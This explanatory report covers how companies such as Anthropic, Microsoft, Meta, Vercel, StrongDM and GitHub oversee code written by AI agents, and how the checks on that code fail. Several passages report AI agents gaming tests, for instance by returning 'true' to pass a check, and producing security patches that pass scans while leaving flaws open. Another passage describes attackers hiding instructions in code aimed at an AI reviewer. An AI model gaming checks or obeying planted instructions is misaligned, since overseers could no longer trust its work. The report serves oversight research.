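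That advice is hard to reconcile with a 13.6% detection rate. It makes more sense if the user sees few prompts, knows the system and has something to lose, none of which was true of the testers. But fewer prompts alone may not be enough. In another of Yan's groups, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and referred ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time, so they blocked slightly less often than the people who had to answer every prompt. When Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, the user faces similarly hard decisions and may readily approve many of the actions.

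Letting people set their own rules in advance didn't solve this either. Yan's third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when prompted. A "never" rule would have blocked those actions without relying on anyone's attention later. The group's overall blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided everything case by case.

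In Claude Code, a "deny" rule blocks matching actions in every mode, and an "ask" rule prompts the user even in auto mode. The agency could forbid agents to delete anything from the live database and require a prompt for other changes to it, so that Ana sees a handful of requests a month about a system she knows. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve sending secrets or code outside the organisation. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which takes more thought than clicking "allow".

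An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all his own coding but not for work that affects other people, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf, he approves each comment before it goes out.

Developers who might give their agents more freedom also want protection that doesn't depend on approvals. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers were asked what would persuade them to give that freedom, and more than half of the answers called for firm limits on agents, visible actions or changes that are easy to undo. For example, a backup of the invoice table would protect Ana from a bad command whether or not she had read the prompt.

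Fewer prompts also mean more code for Ben. Anthropic reports that people on business plans who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though they may already have been the busier developers.

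## Microsoft: what reviewers say makes the volume manageable

Kaia Newman, Christian Bird, Jenna Butler and Emerson Murphy-Hill asked reviewers at Microsoft how they were coping with pull requests from coding agents. They interviewed 24 developers and then surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026, publishing the results that November in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The answers describe how the work feels and which practices reviewers like. They did not measure whether those practices save time or catch more faults.

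### Who answered

The 17 interviewees were not typical reviewers. Newman and colleagues recruited them from two large shared codebases, starting with the people who had commented on the most pull requests in the previous six weeks. They chose most of the others because those people seemed to be using AI for review.

For the survey, the researchers randomly selected 50,000 of the people who had commented on Microsoft's development platform in the previous six weeks. They emailed 28,130 of them, in waves, until they had enough answers. The 2,590 usable responses amount to 9% of those emailed, and only 6% finished the survey.

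Nine in ten people did not answer, so the results could be biased in either direction. Frustrated reviewers may have been more likely to respond, while the most overloaded may not have had time. The sample also left out anyone who had approved every change without comment for six weeks, and those are the reviewers whose reading is most in doubt.

To keep the survey short, the researchers put most questions to only some respondents. The questions comparing the present with the time before AI-written code got between 242 and 322 answers each, except the one on keeping up, which got 825. With about 300 answers, chance can shift a percentage by five or six points.

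### More to read and less patience for it

| Compared with before authors used AI | More often, harder or agree | Less often, easier or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with reviews is hard | 56% | 22% |
| Pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| I reviewed less thoroughly than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Author could not explain a change | 49% | 26% |
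| Code looked right but was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| Description lacked context I needed | 20% | 47% |
| Review leaves me more mentally drained | 56% | 24% |

The remaining respondents reported no change or had no view.

In the survey, 71% of reviewers agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI tools now fix many small faults before a person sees the code. Others no longer had time to read every line. Reviews also now include some design work that used to happen earlier. In the survey, 44% said authors discuss designs with them less in advance, and 20% disagreed.

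Reviewing for intent would not have protected Ana's customers, because her change does what she intended and Ben could approve the idea without noticing the deleted line. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analyses blog posts and Reddit threads about code review, with help from language models. Some of the practitioners it quotes worry that reviewers who look only at intent gradually stop understanding how their systems work, which the researchers call "comprehension debt". This debt can build up even when the reviewer is paying close attention.

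A survey of 377 people by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, suggests that partial understanding is already common. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 58% of respondents understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail. Another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes tests. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review, so it has an interest in showing that people can't keep up.

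The admission about thoroughness seems to conflict with Chen and Stratton's data, in which reviewers commented more after firms adopted agents. Woodruff adds that active review, not counting the wait for a reviewer, took 58.5% longer. Both could be true, because a reviewer who spends 50% longer on a pull request that has doubled in size may still give it less time than they think it needs.

More changes can also get reviewed while the reviews become less thorough. In a sample of public GitHub projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same share as for people's pull requests. They warn that how much of the review appears independent depends on whether the developer who started the agent is counted as a reviewer or as the author.

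Interviewees were especially frustrated by authors who hadn't read their own code. One asked why a change was there and was told that the AI had made it and the author had left it in. Another spent hours coaching an agent while the author only relayed messages. Reviewers could also no longer go easy on a colleague with a good record, because they didn't know how much of the work was that colleague's. In the University of Saskatchewan survey behind *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 29.3% said unclear ownership would make them pause over an AI-written pull request, compared with 14.6% for one written by a person.

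Far more survey respondents said missing context in descriptions had become rarer than said it had become more common, and they were evenly split on whether changes lacked evidence of testing. Interviewees, however, complained that AI-written descriptions leave out the reason for a change and that AI-written tests may check very little. AI may have made descriptions and tests more common without making them good. Interviewees also reported more repeated mistakes and ignored comments, while survey respondents said both had become less frequent. Most interviewees had unusually heavy review loads, and some worked on old code that AI handles badly, so the burden may fall mainly on a minority of reviewers.

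Fatigue is more widespread. Besides the 56% who feel more drained, 53% said they have less patience and focus for review, and 62% said review feels less like mentoring. Reviewers have less reason to write a careful explanation if the author will paste it into an agent. Pressure from authors makes this worse. One interviewee said, "they want an approval, they don't want a review."

### Why AI reviewers have not brought relief

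Of the Microsoft developers surveyed, 82% had used AI for review themselves and 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on a pull request. Most said AI had improved the quality of their reviews (78%, compared with 4% who said it had made them worse) and made them faster (68%, compared with 11% who said slower).

Yet across four measures, Newman and colleagues found no sign that people who used AI for review or saw its comments had less trouble keeping up, even if they did so often. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more trouble than those who hadn't.

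Overloaded reviewers may be more likely to turn to AI. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could otherwise fill eight hours a day. The comparison didn't adjust for how many pull requests each person received, so it can't show whether these reviewers would be even further behind without AI.

Growing volume could also cancel out the time saved. Suppose Ben reviews 20 pull requests a week at 15 minutes each, which takes five hours. With an AI reviewer's help he needs 12 minutes for each, but he now receives 26 pull requests a week, so review takes 5.2 hours. He can truthfully say both that AI makes him faster and that he is struggling to keep up.

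Reviewers also have to read what the AI writes. Respondents said that, at least half the time, AI comments missed important issues (54% of respondents), were too long or complex (53%), were not worth leaving (42%) or were hard to verify (28%). Meta's *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a similar problem, with existing AI reviewers commenting too much on style and too little on correctness and security. Reviewers who get many comments about naming still have to look for more serious problems themselves, such as a missing permission check.

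The reported gain in quality also calls for some caution, because the doctors who missed most of the planted errors trusted their AI drafts too. Among respondents, 46% worried at least half the time after relying on AI that they hadn't looked closely enough themselves. They suggested remedies for most problems with AI review, such as giving it more context or running it several times, but none for this problem.

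### Moving the checking to the author

Respondents also marked which practices other than AI tools they had used or seen, and picked the two that helped most. Few teams had tried some of these practices, so the last column gives a rough estimate of how many of the people who had used or seen a practice put it in their top two.

| Practice | Used or seen | In top two | Top two among those who knew it |
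|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own work first | 41% | 27% | About 65% |
| Authors explain intent and decisions | 36% | 26% | About 70% |
| Document unwritten knowledge | 40% | 19% | About 50% |
| Management encourages review | 27% | 16% | About 60% |
| Submit only finished work | 41% | 15% | About 35% |
| Block very large changes | 18% | 11% | About 60% |
| Assign more people or hours | 31% | 11% | About 35% |

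The estimates are biased towards practices known to people who had seen few others, because those people had fewer options to choose from. Still, adding reviewers did poorly by either measure, and the two favourite practices both require more from authors.

When authors check their own changes first, they can fix obvious faults before anyone else spends time on them. Ana might run an AI reviewer on her pull request and go through its comments. She knows what she asked the agent to do, so she can dismiss a mistaken comment faster than Ben, her reviewer, could, and neither has to wait for the other to reply. Respondents rated this practice highest among those involving AI, and 69% had used or seen it. One engineering manager asks his team to run its review agent before submitting, then runs it again himself to see whether they did.

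This practice could also slow the growth of the queue. If Ana has to spend fifteen minutes checking each pull request, she can't submit twenty in an afternoon, however fast her agents write them. In Naito's model, slowing the queue's growth gains more time than adding reviewers does.

It works only if authors really check. According to TechRadar's *AI is helping coders save time*, 61% of respondents to a Linux Foundation survey said they review code in detail before submitting it, so many don't. An author might also hand the review back to the agent. In the LeadDev survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. If Ana's agent missed the importance of the ownership check, asking it again may not help.

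The author's check also shouldn't replace someone else's. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%.

When Ana states the intent of her change, Ben doesn't have to work it out from the code. If she writes that the change should speed up the invoice page without altering who can see an invoice, he has a specific claim to test, and the deleted line contradicts it. One interviewee asks authors to submit, with the code, a short plan that explains the design and why they chose it. An agent can write a fluent plan, so Ana would need to check that it matches what she wants.

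Respondents to the survey by Rahman and colleagues suggested that authors add evidence suited to the change, such as notes on how to undo a database change, measurements for a claimed speed-up, and tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. Requiring the test to fail on the old code rules out tests that would have passed without the change, and a reviewer can confirm the result in seconds.

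Writing down unwritten rules takes longer but can save time on many later reviews. Ben may know that every page showing an invoice must check who owns the invoice, but nobody has written the rule down. Once it is in a file that the agents read, they are less likely to break it, an AI reviewer can look for violations, and Ben doesn't have to explain it again. About a third of respondents said AI review gave wrong feedback at least half the time because it lacked this sort of knowledge. One interviewee warned that agents can treat loose habits as strict rules once someone documents them, which creates new arguments.

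Submitting only finished work means the code builds, the tests pass and the author doesn't expect to keep changing it. Otherwise, Ben may read one version on Monday and two more by Wednesday. Teams can enforce much of this with software, though passing tests would have made Ana's faulty change look ready.

All these ratings come from people answering as reviewers, who tend to like practices that reduce their own work. Authors would lose some of the time that agents save them, and total effort might not fall. There is still a reasonable case for giving authors this work, because they chose to make the change and usually know the most about its purpose. When LeadDev asked who is accountable if AI writes and reviews a change and software merges it, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it.

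Employers would have to reward the extra care. One interviewee mentioned having to merge three pull requests a week, and others thought such numbers mattered more in performance reviews than good reviewing. In the LeadDev survey, 30% said their organisations track how much AI processing they use, but only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production.

### Smaller changes and selective reading

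Size limits address the complaint that had grown most, with 47% of respondents saying pull requests were too large at least half the time. Splitting 1,000 lines into five pull requests leaves as much code to read, but each piece is easier to hold in mind and can go to someone who knows that part of the system. The drawback is that someone reviewing one piece may miss a fault in how the pieces fit together. One interviewee's team already had so many interdependent pull requests open at once that nobody could tell what merging them would do.

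Salesforce kept large changes and altered how reviewers see them. *Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, reports that the company's code volume had grown by about 30% and that pull requests often exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Review time for the largest ones levelled off or fell, which the company took as a sign that reviewers were no longer really engaging with them. It built a tool that groups related edits by purpose, so reviewers see a change to the server next to the change to the page that uses it. Appajodu and Boyapati give no figures on whether reviewers catch more this way.

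Many Microsoft reviewers manage the volume by reading selectively. In all, 57% said they prioritise certain things within a pull request, 40% sort their queue by importance or by where they can contribute most, and 36% judge a change's risk before deciding how much attention to give it. Their ratings of these habits were too close to identify a favourite.

Reading selectively saves reviewers time even when they choose the wrong changes to read closely. Ana's change looks like a routine speed-up, so Ben might reasonably leave it until last and skim it. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny, and only 18% said they regularly have enough context to judge how much a change could affect.

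## Meta: using predicted risk to decide how much review a change gets

A model at Meta gives every proposed change a risk score, an estimate of how likely the change is to cause harm, so reviewers know which changes need the closest reading. Meta first used the scores to hold back risky changes at busy times. It now also uses them to let hundreds of thousands of low-risk changes go live without a person's approval.

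### What the score predicts

According to Meta (2025), its Diff Risk Score predicts whether a proposed change (a "diff" at Meta) will cause a production incident, a serious failure in software already in use. Meta investigates its incidents and records which change, if any, triggered each one, so it has many past changes labelled harmful or harmless. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained models on 855,282 of these changes, of which 1,981 (0.23%) had caused incidents.

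Meta's earlier model was a simple statistical formula that used about a dozen facts about each change, such as how many files it touched, how experienced its author was and whether those files had been involved in an incident before. It did not use the code itself, so it could flag as risky a change that only added comments to a file with past incidents. Its successor is a language model that processes the title, the test plan and the edits. Meta trained it to output 1 for changes that had caused an incident and 0 for the others. A new change's risk score is the probability that the model assigns to 1.

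Abreu and colleagues tested the models on 181,052 later changes from one part of the company, with 305 incidents among them. They ranked the changes by score and counted how many incidents fell above each of the three cut-offs Meta uses. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Changes held back | Share of incidents caught | Held changes that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 26.2% | About 0.9% |
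| Riskiest 10% | 42.3% | About 0.7% |
| Riskiest 50% | 88.5% | About 0.3% |

Holding back 5% of changes at random would catch about 5% of the incidents, so the model is far better than chance. But more than 99% of the changes it flagged were harmless, and the half it rated safer still contained about 35 incidents, or one in every 2,600 changes.

The model can learn only from harm that somebody noticed. If no customer reported seeing a stranger's invoice, Ana's change would enter the training data as harmless, and the model would learn that deletions like hers are safe.

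### Holding back risky changes

Meta used to freeze its code during holidays and big events, blocking nearly all changes. Later it asked experts to list the most dangerous folders and restricted only changes to those. In *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (2025), Mockus, Abreu and colleagues checked the lists against past changes. The lists would have held back 27.3% of all changes and 38% of those that caused incidents. A model holding back the same number of changes would have held back 60.8% of those that caused incidents. But the experts were judging folders rather than individual changes, so this doesn't show that the model beats an expert who reads the change.

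A team can use risk scores to decide what share of changes to hold back. A developer whose change is over the limit can rework it, wait for the freeze to end or give a reason for an exception. In a three-day freeze in July 2023, Meta held back 26% of changes, then let about a third of those through because the developer had given a reason. In the winter 2023 freeze, developers landed 42% more changes than a year earlier, while incidents fell by 52%. Mockus and colleagues had no comparison group, so other improvements may explain part of the fall. Some freezes also mainly postpone failures. Teams hold changes over a weekend largely so that any failures happen on a weekday, when more engineers are around to fix them.

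In one version of the model, more reviewers and better test coverage predicted higher risk. Mockus and colleagues think this is because engineers already take extra care over changes that worry them, and some of those changes still fail. Meta couldn't deploy a model that developers could read as advice to get less review, so it chose other predictors that worked about as well. The same problem affects any simple comparison of reviewed and unreviewed changes.

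In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues report an experiment at Meta on giving risky changes more review. They randomly split 15,794 of the riskiest changes into two groups. For one group, the system assigned an extra reviewer and warned the author if they tried to go ahead without approval from that person or another recommended reviewer. Reviewers left about 6% more comments on these changes and authors abandoned 13% more of them, but reviewers spent only 1% more time actively reading. The experiment didn't measure whether fewer incidents followed.

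Other companies use similar models. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Amazon Prime Video, where a bad change during a live event is especially damaging. The model predicts risk from the code edits themselves, and its threshold favours catching risky changes over avoiding false alarms.

### Approving low-risk changes without a person

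In 2026 Meta described a system called RADAR, which lets changes with low risk scores skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer had risen 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and that reviewers were getting to a shrinking share of changes within a day.

Suppose Meta's coding agent removes unused code. The agent works from a runbook, a prewritten set of instructions for one type of job. RADAR first checks the runbook's record over the past 60 days, which must include no incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people. Fixed rules then exclude certain code, such as anything open-source. Next, the risk score has to be low enough. Finally, an AI reviewer reads the edits and approves them only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every edit fits a safe category, such as formatting or extra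 tests. Any sign of a bug or security flaw sends the change to a person. An approved change is merged after a set waiting period, during which someone can still reject it.

For runbooks with strong records, the safest half of changes can qualify. The threshold is the safest fifth for most other AI sources and, by default, the safest 5% for changes written by people. Meta therefore lets a larger share of some AI-generated changes qualify than of its own engineers' changes, presumably because a runbook does one narrow job many times and has a record to judge. That record provides less evidence once people stop reviewing the runbook's changes, because people rarely reject changes they haven't read. One part of the company effectively skips the score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer.

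RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and landed more than 331,000. Developers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused incidents one-fiftieth as often. These ratios overstate the benefit of RADAR's review, because it selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. In the 2024 test, the safer half of changes caused only about an eighth as many incidents as the riskier half, so sorting by risk score creates a large gap even if review makes no difference. A footnote provides more useful evidence. Experts who examined the incidents apparently concluded that human reviewers wouldn't have caught any of them, though Adams and colleagues don't say how many incidents there were.

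Vercel, a web hosting company, tried something similar on a smaller scale. Its *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a classifier that labels each pull request high or low risk. Changes to logins, payments or data integrity are high risk and need human review. An agent approves low-risk changes, such as those to styling and documentation. Before the trial, people had approved over half of the pull requests without comment.

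During the trial, 671 low-risk pull requests skipped review, and developers reverted none of them. They reverted two of the 513 low-risk ones that people reviewed. The difference could easily be due to chance, and people chose which ones to review, but if many of the unreviewed changes had been bad, developers would have reverted some.

### Close review of a few or thin review of all

In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 changes are harmful, and a risk score places 70 of those among the riskiest 2,000. Reviewers spend fifteen minutes on each of the 2,000, or 500 hours in total. They catch half of the harmful changes they see, which is 35, but the 30 outside that group go unreviewed. If they spread the same hours over all 10,000 changes, each would get three minutes, and they might catch only 15 of the harmful ones.

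| Harmful changes | Riskiest 2,000 reviewed closely | All 10,000 reviewed thinly |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 35 | 15 |
| Read and approved | 35 | 85 |
| Never seen | 30 | 0 |

Close review of the risky group catches more than twice as many harmful changes as thin review, although nobody looks at 80% of the changes. This advantage depends on how well the score predicts risk. If it were no better than chance, the 2,000 changes would contain about 20 harmful ones and reviewers would catch ten, fewer than with thin review. The two approaches catch the same number when the riskiest 2,000 changes contain 30 harmful ones. With Meta's 2024 model, reviewers would catch more than that by reading only the riskiest 1,000, since the model's riskiest tenth contained 42% of the incidents.

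The advantage also depends on reviewers using the extra time. If they caught only 20% of the harmful changes they saw, they would stop 14, which is no better than skimming every change. Having fewer changes to read should help them. So should the higher share of harmful changes, 3.5% instead of 1%, because people are worse at finding faults when faults are rare.

Vercel's results are mixed on this point. Each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and large high-risk changes got their first review in 9 hours instead of 24.7. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%. But they still rubber-stamped 11.9% of high-risk changes, barely down from 12.4%. The only rollback linked to an incident during the trial involved a change that the classifier had flagged as high risk and a person had reviewed and approved. This is a real example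 of the "read and approved" row of the table.

### Auditing what nobody read

The 30 harmful changes that nobody reviewed will stay hidden until something breaks or somebody checks them. The team can look for them with a random audit, in which people closely read a sample of the unreviewed changes.

Suppose the team audits 300 of the 8,000 unreviewed changes and finds nothing harmful. If a share p of them were harmful, the chance of such a clean sample would be about

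(1 − p)³⁰⁰

which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The team can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. (A quick approximation is three divided by the sample size.) One per cent of 8,000 is 80 harmful changes, and the true number in the example is 30, a rate of just under 0.4%. At that rate, nearly a third of such audits would find nothing.

A clean sample of 750 would lower the limit to 0.4%, but a sample that large would usually include two or three of the harmful changes. The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every harmful change they read. If they catch half, the limit after 300 clean results is 2%.

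Vercel did a similar calculation for its 671 unreviewed pull requests and put the upper limit on the revert rate at 0.6%. Unlike a count of reverts, an audit by people who read the code could find a missing permission check before a customer does.

Audits are a poor way to confirm that harm is very rare. To show that it was as rare as one change in 2,600, the incident rate in the safer half of Meta's test, auditors would need to check about 7,800 changes and find no harm in any of them. That would take 1,950 hours at fifteen minutes per change. Sampling is better at revealing that something has gone badly wrong, as with Carla's batch. If 3% of the unreviewed group had become harmful, a sample of 300 would contain about nine harmful changes, and each would give the model an example of harm that never caused an incident.

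Adams and colleagues don't describe any audit of this kind. Meta could also send a random tenth of the changes that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers and compare the incidents that follow with those that follow the rest. Meta could then measure what human review adds for these changes, which it can't do with its current figures.

### The case for ending human code review

Some developers would remove the human reviewer from risky changes too. StrongDM, a security software company, set up a three-person team in July 2025 to build software using only AI agents. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, StrongDM co-founder McCarthy (2026) gives two of the team's rules as "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

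According to McCarthy, AI models used to pile up errors when they worked as agents for a long time, until the program collapsed, but from late 2024 newer models began to "compound correctness" instead. McCarthy argues that if agents can keep improving a program by themselves, a person who reads each change slows them down, and the team's effort is better spent describing what the software should do and testing whether it does it.

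Ordinary tests weren't enough because the agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that always returned "true" to pass a narrow test. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often stored them outside the code so the agents couldn't see them. A language model judges whether each run through a scenario would satisfy the user, and the team tracks the fraction that would. Agents also built imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs, so the team could run thousands of scenarios an hour without using the real services.

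At Ana's agency, one scenario might check that customers can't open each other's invoices. It would catch Ana's bug every time, no matter how tired Ben was.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a similar project at OpenAI, in which the company's Codex agent wrote every line of a product, including the tests. The product has daily users inside the company. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, and describes the division of labour as "Humans steer. Agents execute." According to ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code*, the team also did not use human code review.

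Both teams still rely on people to decide what to build and what counts as working. After release, monitoring replaces part of the reviewer's work. Meta releases changes in stages and watches for problems so that it can undo a bad change quickly, and Vercel decided in advance to end its trial if reverts exceeded three times the usual rate. Monitoring and reverting work well for visible, reversible faults, such as a page that crashes, but do little for a leaked invoice, because reverting the change doesn't undo the leak.

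The approach is also expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI processing. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, puts that at $20,000 a month and finds the method much less interesting at that price. The $20,000 is more than 20 times what the company with the doubling target was spending per developer on Claude Code.

### How scores and scenarios can fail

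A risk score trained on past incidents may miss new kinds of failure. Abreu and colleagues trained their models on changes from 2022 and early 2023, before agents wrote much code, and they warn that performance may decline without retraining. Even with retraining, a model learns about a new kind of failure only after it has happened often enough to leave a pattern. Scenarios have a similar gap because they cover only the situations somebody thought of. Ana's change would pass every test with a simulated customer if nobody at the agency had thought to include a stranger's invoice.

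Software can also do what its specification asks and still be wrong. Suppose Ana asks for a page that lists everyone's unpaid invoices, forgetting that concert halls can log in too. An agent could build it perfectly, and scenarios based on the same request would pass. Ben might ask why the halls need to see everyone's invoices. He could ask this after reading only the specification, so the example supports involving a second person more than it supports having one read every line of code. *Harness Engineering*, a response on the programmer Martin Fowler's website to OpenAI's project, similarly recommends directing human input to where it matters most instead of trying to eliminate it.

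Authors can also learn what gets a low risk score. In the experiment by Paraspatki and colleagues, 9.56% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold when the system assigned an extra reviewer. The researchers treat this as a reduction in risk, and much of it may be, but they note that getting under the threshold lets an author avoid the extra reviewer. An author could do that by making the code safer, or by splitting a dangerous change into pieces that each look harmless. The score falls either way, so only incidents or an audit could show which happened. An agent rewarded for merged changes could find such tricks much faster than a person, and StrongDM's agents have already cheated readily on a test.

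An attacker could target the classifier, for example by hiding instructions to it in the code. Vercel strips out invisible characters and never lets its agent approve changes from first-time contributors. It describes the worst case as one low-risk pull request getting automatic approval. That seems too optimistic, since an attacker would be trying to get a high-risk change labelled low-risk. Vercel's other rules limit the damage, because the most sensitive files need a human reviewer regardless of the label.

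Responsibility is harder to settle. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach upends how people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* reports that the open-source project Debian and the security organisation OWASP require human review of every pull request, partly so that a person is responsible. Human approval attaches a name to a change, but a company can just as easily make a named person responsible for a runbook or a set of scenarios.

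## Suggested security fixes: from a reported flaw to an accepted repair

A security repair starts from a flaw that somebody has found, rather than from the kind of request a coding agent usually receives. AI has made it much easier to find flaws and write repairs, but the code's maintainers still have to decide whether each flaw is real and whether the proposed repair removes it. By November 2026, Anthropic had sent maintainers of open-source software more than 5,000 reports of flaws found by its models, and maintainers had fixed only about an eighth of those flaws.

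### From an alert to a suggested fix

Some security scanners trace data from where it enters a program to where it could do harm. Suppose customers of Ana's ticket agency download their tickets as files, and the browser sends the server the name of each file to download. A scanner traces that name to the line of code that opens the file and raises an alert, because an attacker could send `../../passwords` instead. Each `../` moves up one folder, so the server would leave the tickets folder and send the attacker a file of passwords.

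A language model receives the alert and the surrounding code and writes a fix. In this case it adds a line that deletes every `../` from the name before the server opens the file. The agency's tests pass, since no real ticket has `../` in its name. A second scan finds nothing, because this scanner treats any name the code has cleaned as safe. Ben can accept, edit or dismiss the one-line fix, which comes with a sensible explanation.

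The flaw is still there, because an attacker can send `....//` wherever `../` used to work. The new line deletes the `../` in the middle, and the remaining characters form another `../`. A sound repair would work out which file the name leads to and reject anything outside the tickets folder.

Ben could notice this if he asked what the code should guarantee. But the alert and the explanation are both about `../`, so he is more likely to check that `../` is gone. If he accepts the fix, the agency is arguably worse off, because it still has the flaw but no longer has a warning about it.

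### What GitHub checks before a developer sees a fix

GitHub's Copilot Autofix suggests fixes for alerts from CodeQL, the company's scanner. According to GitHub's *What is an Application Card?*, the model receives the alert, code snippets from each place the data passes through, the first ten or so lines of each file involved, and help text on that kind of flaw. GitHub doesn't display suggestions that fail its internal testing. A developer has to accept a suggestion before it takes effect, and can commit it straight to the pull request where the alert appeared.

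GitHub monitors the quality of suggestions by testing them on more than 2,300 alerts from public projects. It merges each suggested fix unedited, runs the scanner and the project's tests, and checks whether the alert has gone, whether new alerts or syntax errors have appeared, and whether any test result has changed. Staff also spot-check many of the successful fixes. The bad fix at Ana's agency would pass all the automatic checks, so only a spot-check could expose it.

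GitHub warns that a suggested fix may leave the flaw in place, repair only part of it or introduce a new one, and that the system "has no understanding of the programmer's intent". A fix may also add a fake software package that someone has published under a name a model is likely to guess. Developers are supposed to catch these problems, but GitHub also says that many of them have little training in secure coding. That is one of its reasons for offering the tool.

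Figures on acceptance are scarce. At the launch, GitHub's *Found means fixed* (2024) reported that the suggestions could fix more than two-thirds of supported alerts with little or no editing. That figure doesn't show how many suggestions developers accepted. A later GitHub post with the same title covered a trial with customers from May to July 2024. Developers in the trial took a median of 28 minutes to commit an automatic fix for an alert in a pull request, compared with an hour and a half to fix one by hand.

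A newer version uses an agent. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) explains that a developer can assign an alert to Copilot, which explores the relevant files, writes a fix, reruns the scan, and revises the fix if necessary. Copilot then opens a draft pull request, usually after two to four minutes. The pull request's summary explains why the fix closes the alert and how Copilot tested it.

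Rerunning the scan is a useful but incomplete check. According to GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning*, it covers only CodeQL's standard set of checks, so it can't confirm a fix for an alert from the extended set or from a company's own rules. An agent that revises its work until the alert disappears also gets several chances to happen on a change that removes the alert without fixing the flaw. A developer can also select several alerts for Copilot to fix in a single pull request, which gives the reviewer a smaller version of Carla's batch.

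### CodeMender's heavier checks

CodeMender, an agent from Google DeepMind, does more testing before anyone sees its fixes. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes how the agent uses a debugger and other tools to look for the root cause of a flaw. It can run the old and new code side by side to compare their behaviour, and feed the program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it breaks. A separate model compares the two versions to check whether the fix has damaged anything. In one case, the crash report pointed to a memory overflow, but the actual mistake was in how the program kept track of nested XML elements. A fix at the site of the crash could easily have silenced the warning without correcting that mistake.

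In October 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers reviewed every CodeMender patch before submitting it to an open-source project, whose maintainers then decided whether to accept it. Over six months, projects accepted 72 fixes. Popa and Flynn don't say how many were submitted, so the acceptance rate is unknown. It would be hard to interpret anyway, because the researchers had already removed the patches they thought were bad.

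Google released a preview of CodeMender to customers in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches* (2026), this version first builds an exploit, a working attack on the flaw, and runs it in an isolated environment to confirm that the flaw is real. It then writes a patch, has a model judge whether the patch breaks anything else, and shows the edits to a developer. Nothing enters the code without manual approval, which now comes from the customer's developer instead of a researcher who works on CodeMender.

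An exploit is better evidence of a flaw than an alert, and a team can run it again after the repair, but it tests only one attack. At Ana's agency, an exploit that sends `../../passwords` would fail after the bad fix, and Ben might take that as proof that the fix works.

### How often the fixes are right

The makers' figures need an outside check, and one published by the password-manager company 1Password is discouraging. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious and complicated flaws in real software. Depending on the run, the model had a single attempt, could revise its patch after feedback from a checking tool, or could explore freely. The researchers also varied the instructions and how complete and accurate the information was. They counted a patch as successful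 only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't wrongly change anything else the program did.

Both models had a low overall success rate. They often closed some of the vulnerable paths and left others open, or added fragile checks that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Some patches subtly changed how the application behaved. The researchers had expected the models to fail or create new flaws more than 30% of the time, and say the results were worse. They conclude that highly automated repair systems are currently more likely to do damage or hide a flaw than to fix one.

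That conclusion probably goes too far for routine alerts. The six flaws were hard by design, and the results combine runs in which the model had good information with runs in which it didn't. GitHub's 2,300 alerts come from code that already has tests, and many are probably standard mistakes with standard repairs. So GitHub's optimistic results and 1Password's pessimistic ones could both be accurate. Models also improve quickly, as Yang and colleagues found with AI reviewers, and 1Password began its work in May 2026. But even if newer models produce fewer fixes that pass the tests and leave the cause of the flaw in place, such fixes are a problem for any approver who relies on passing tests.

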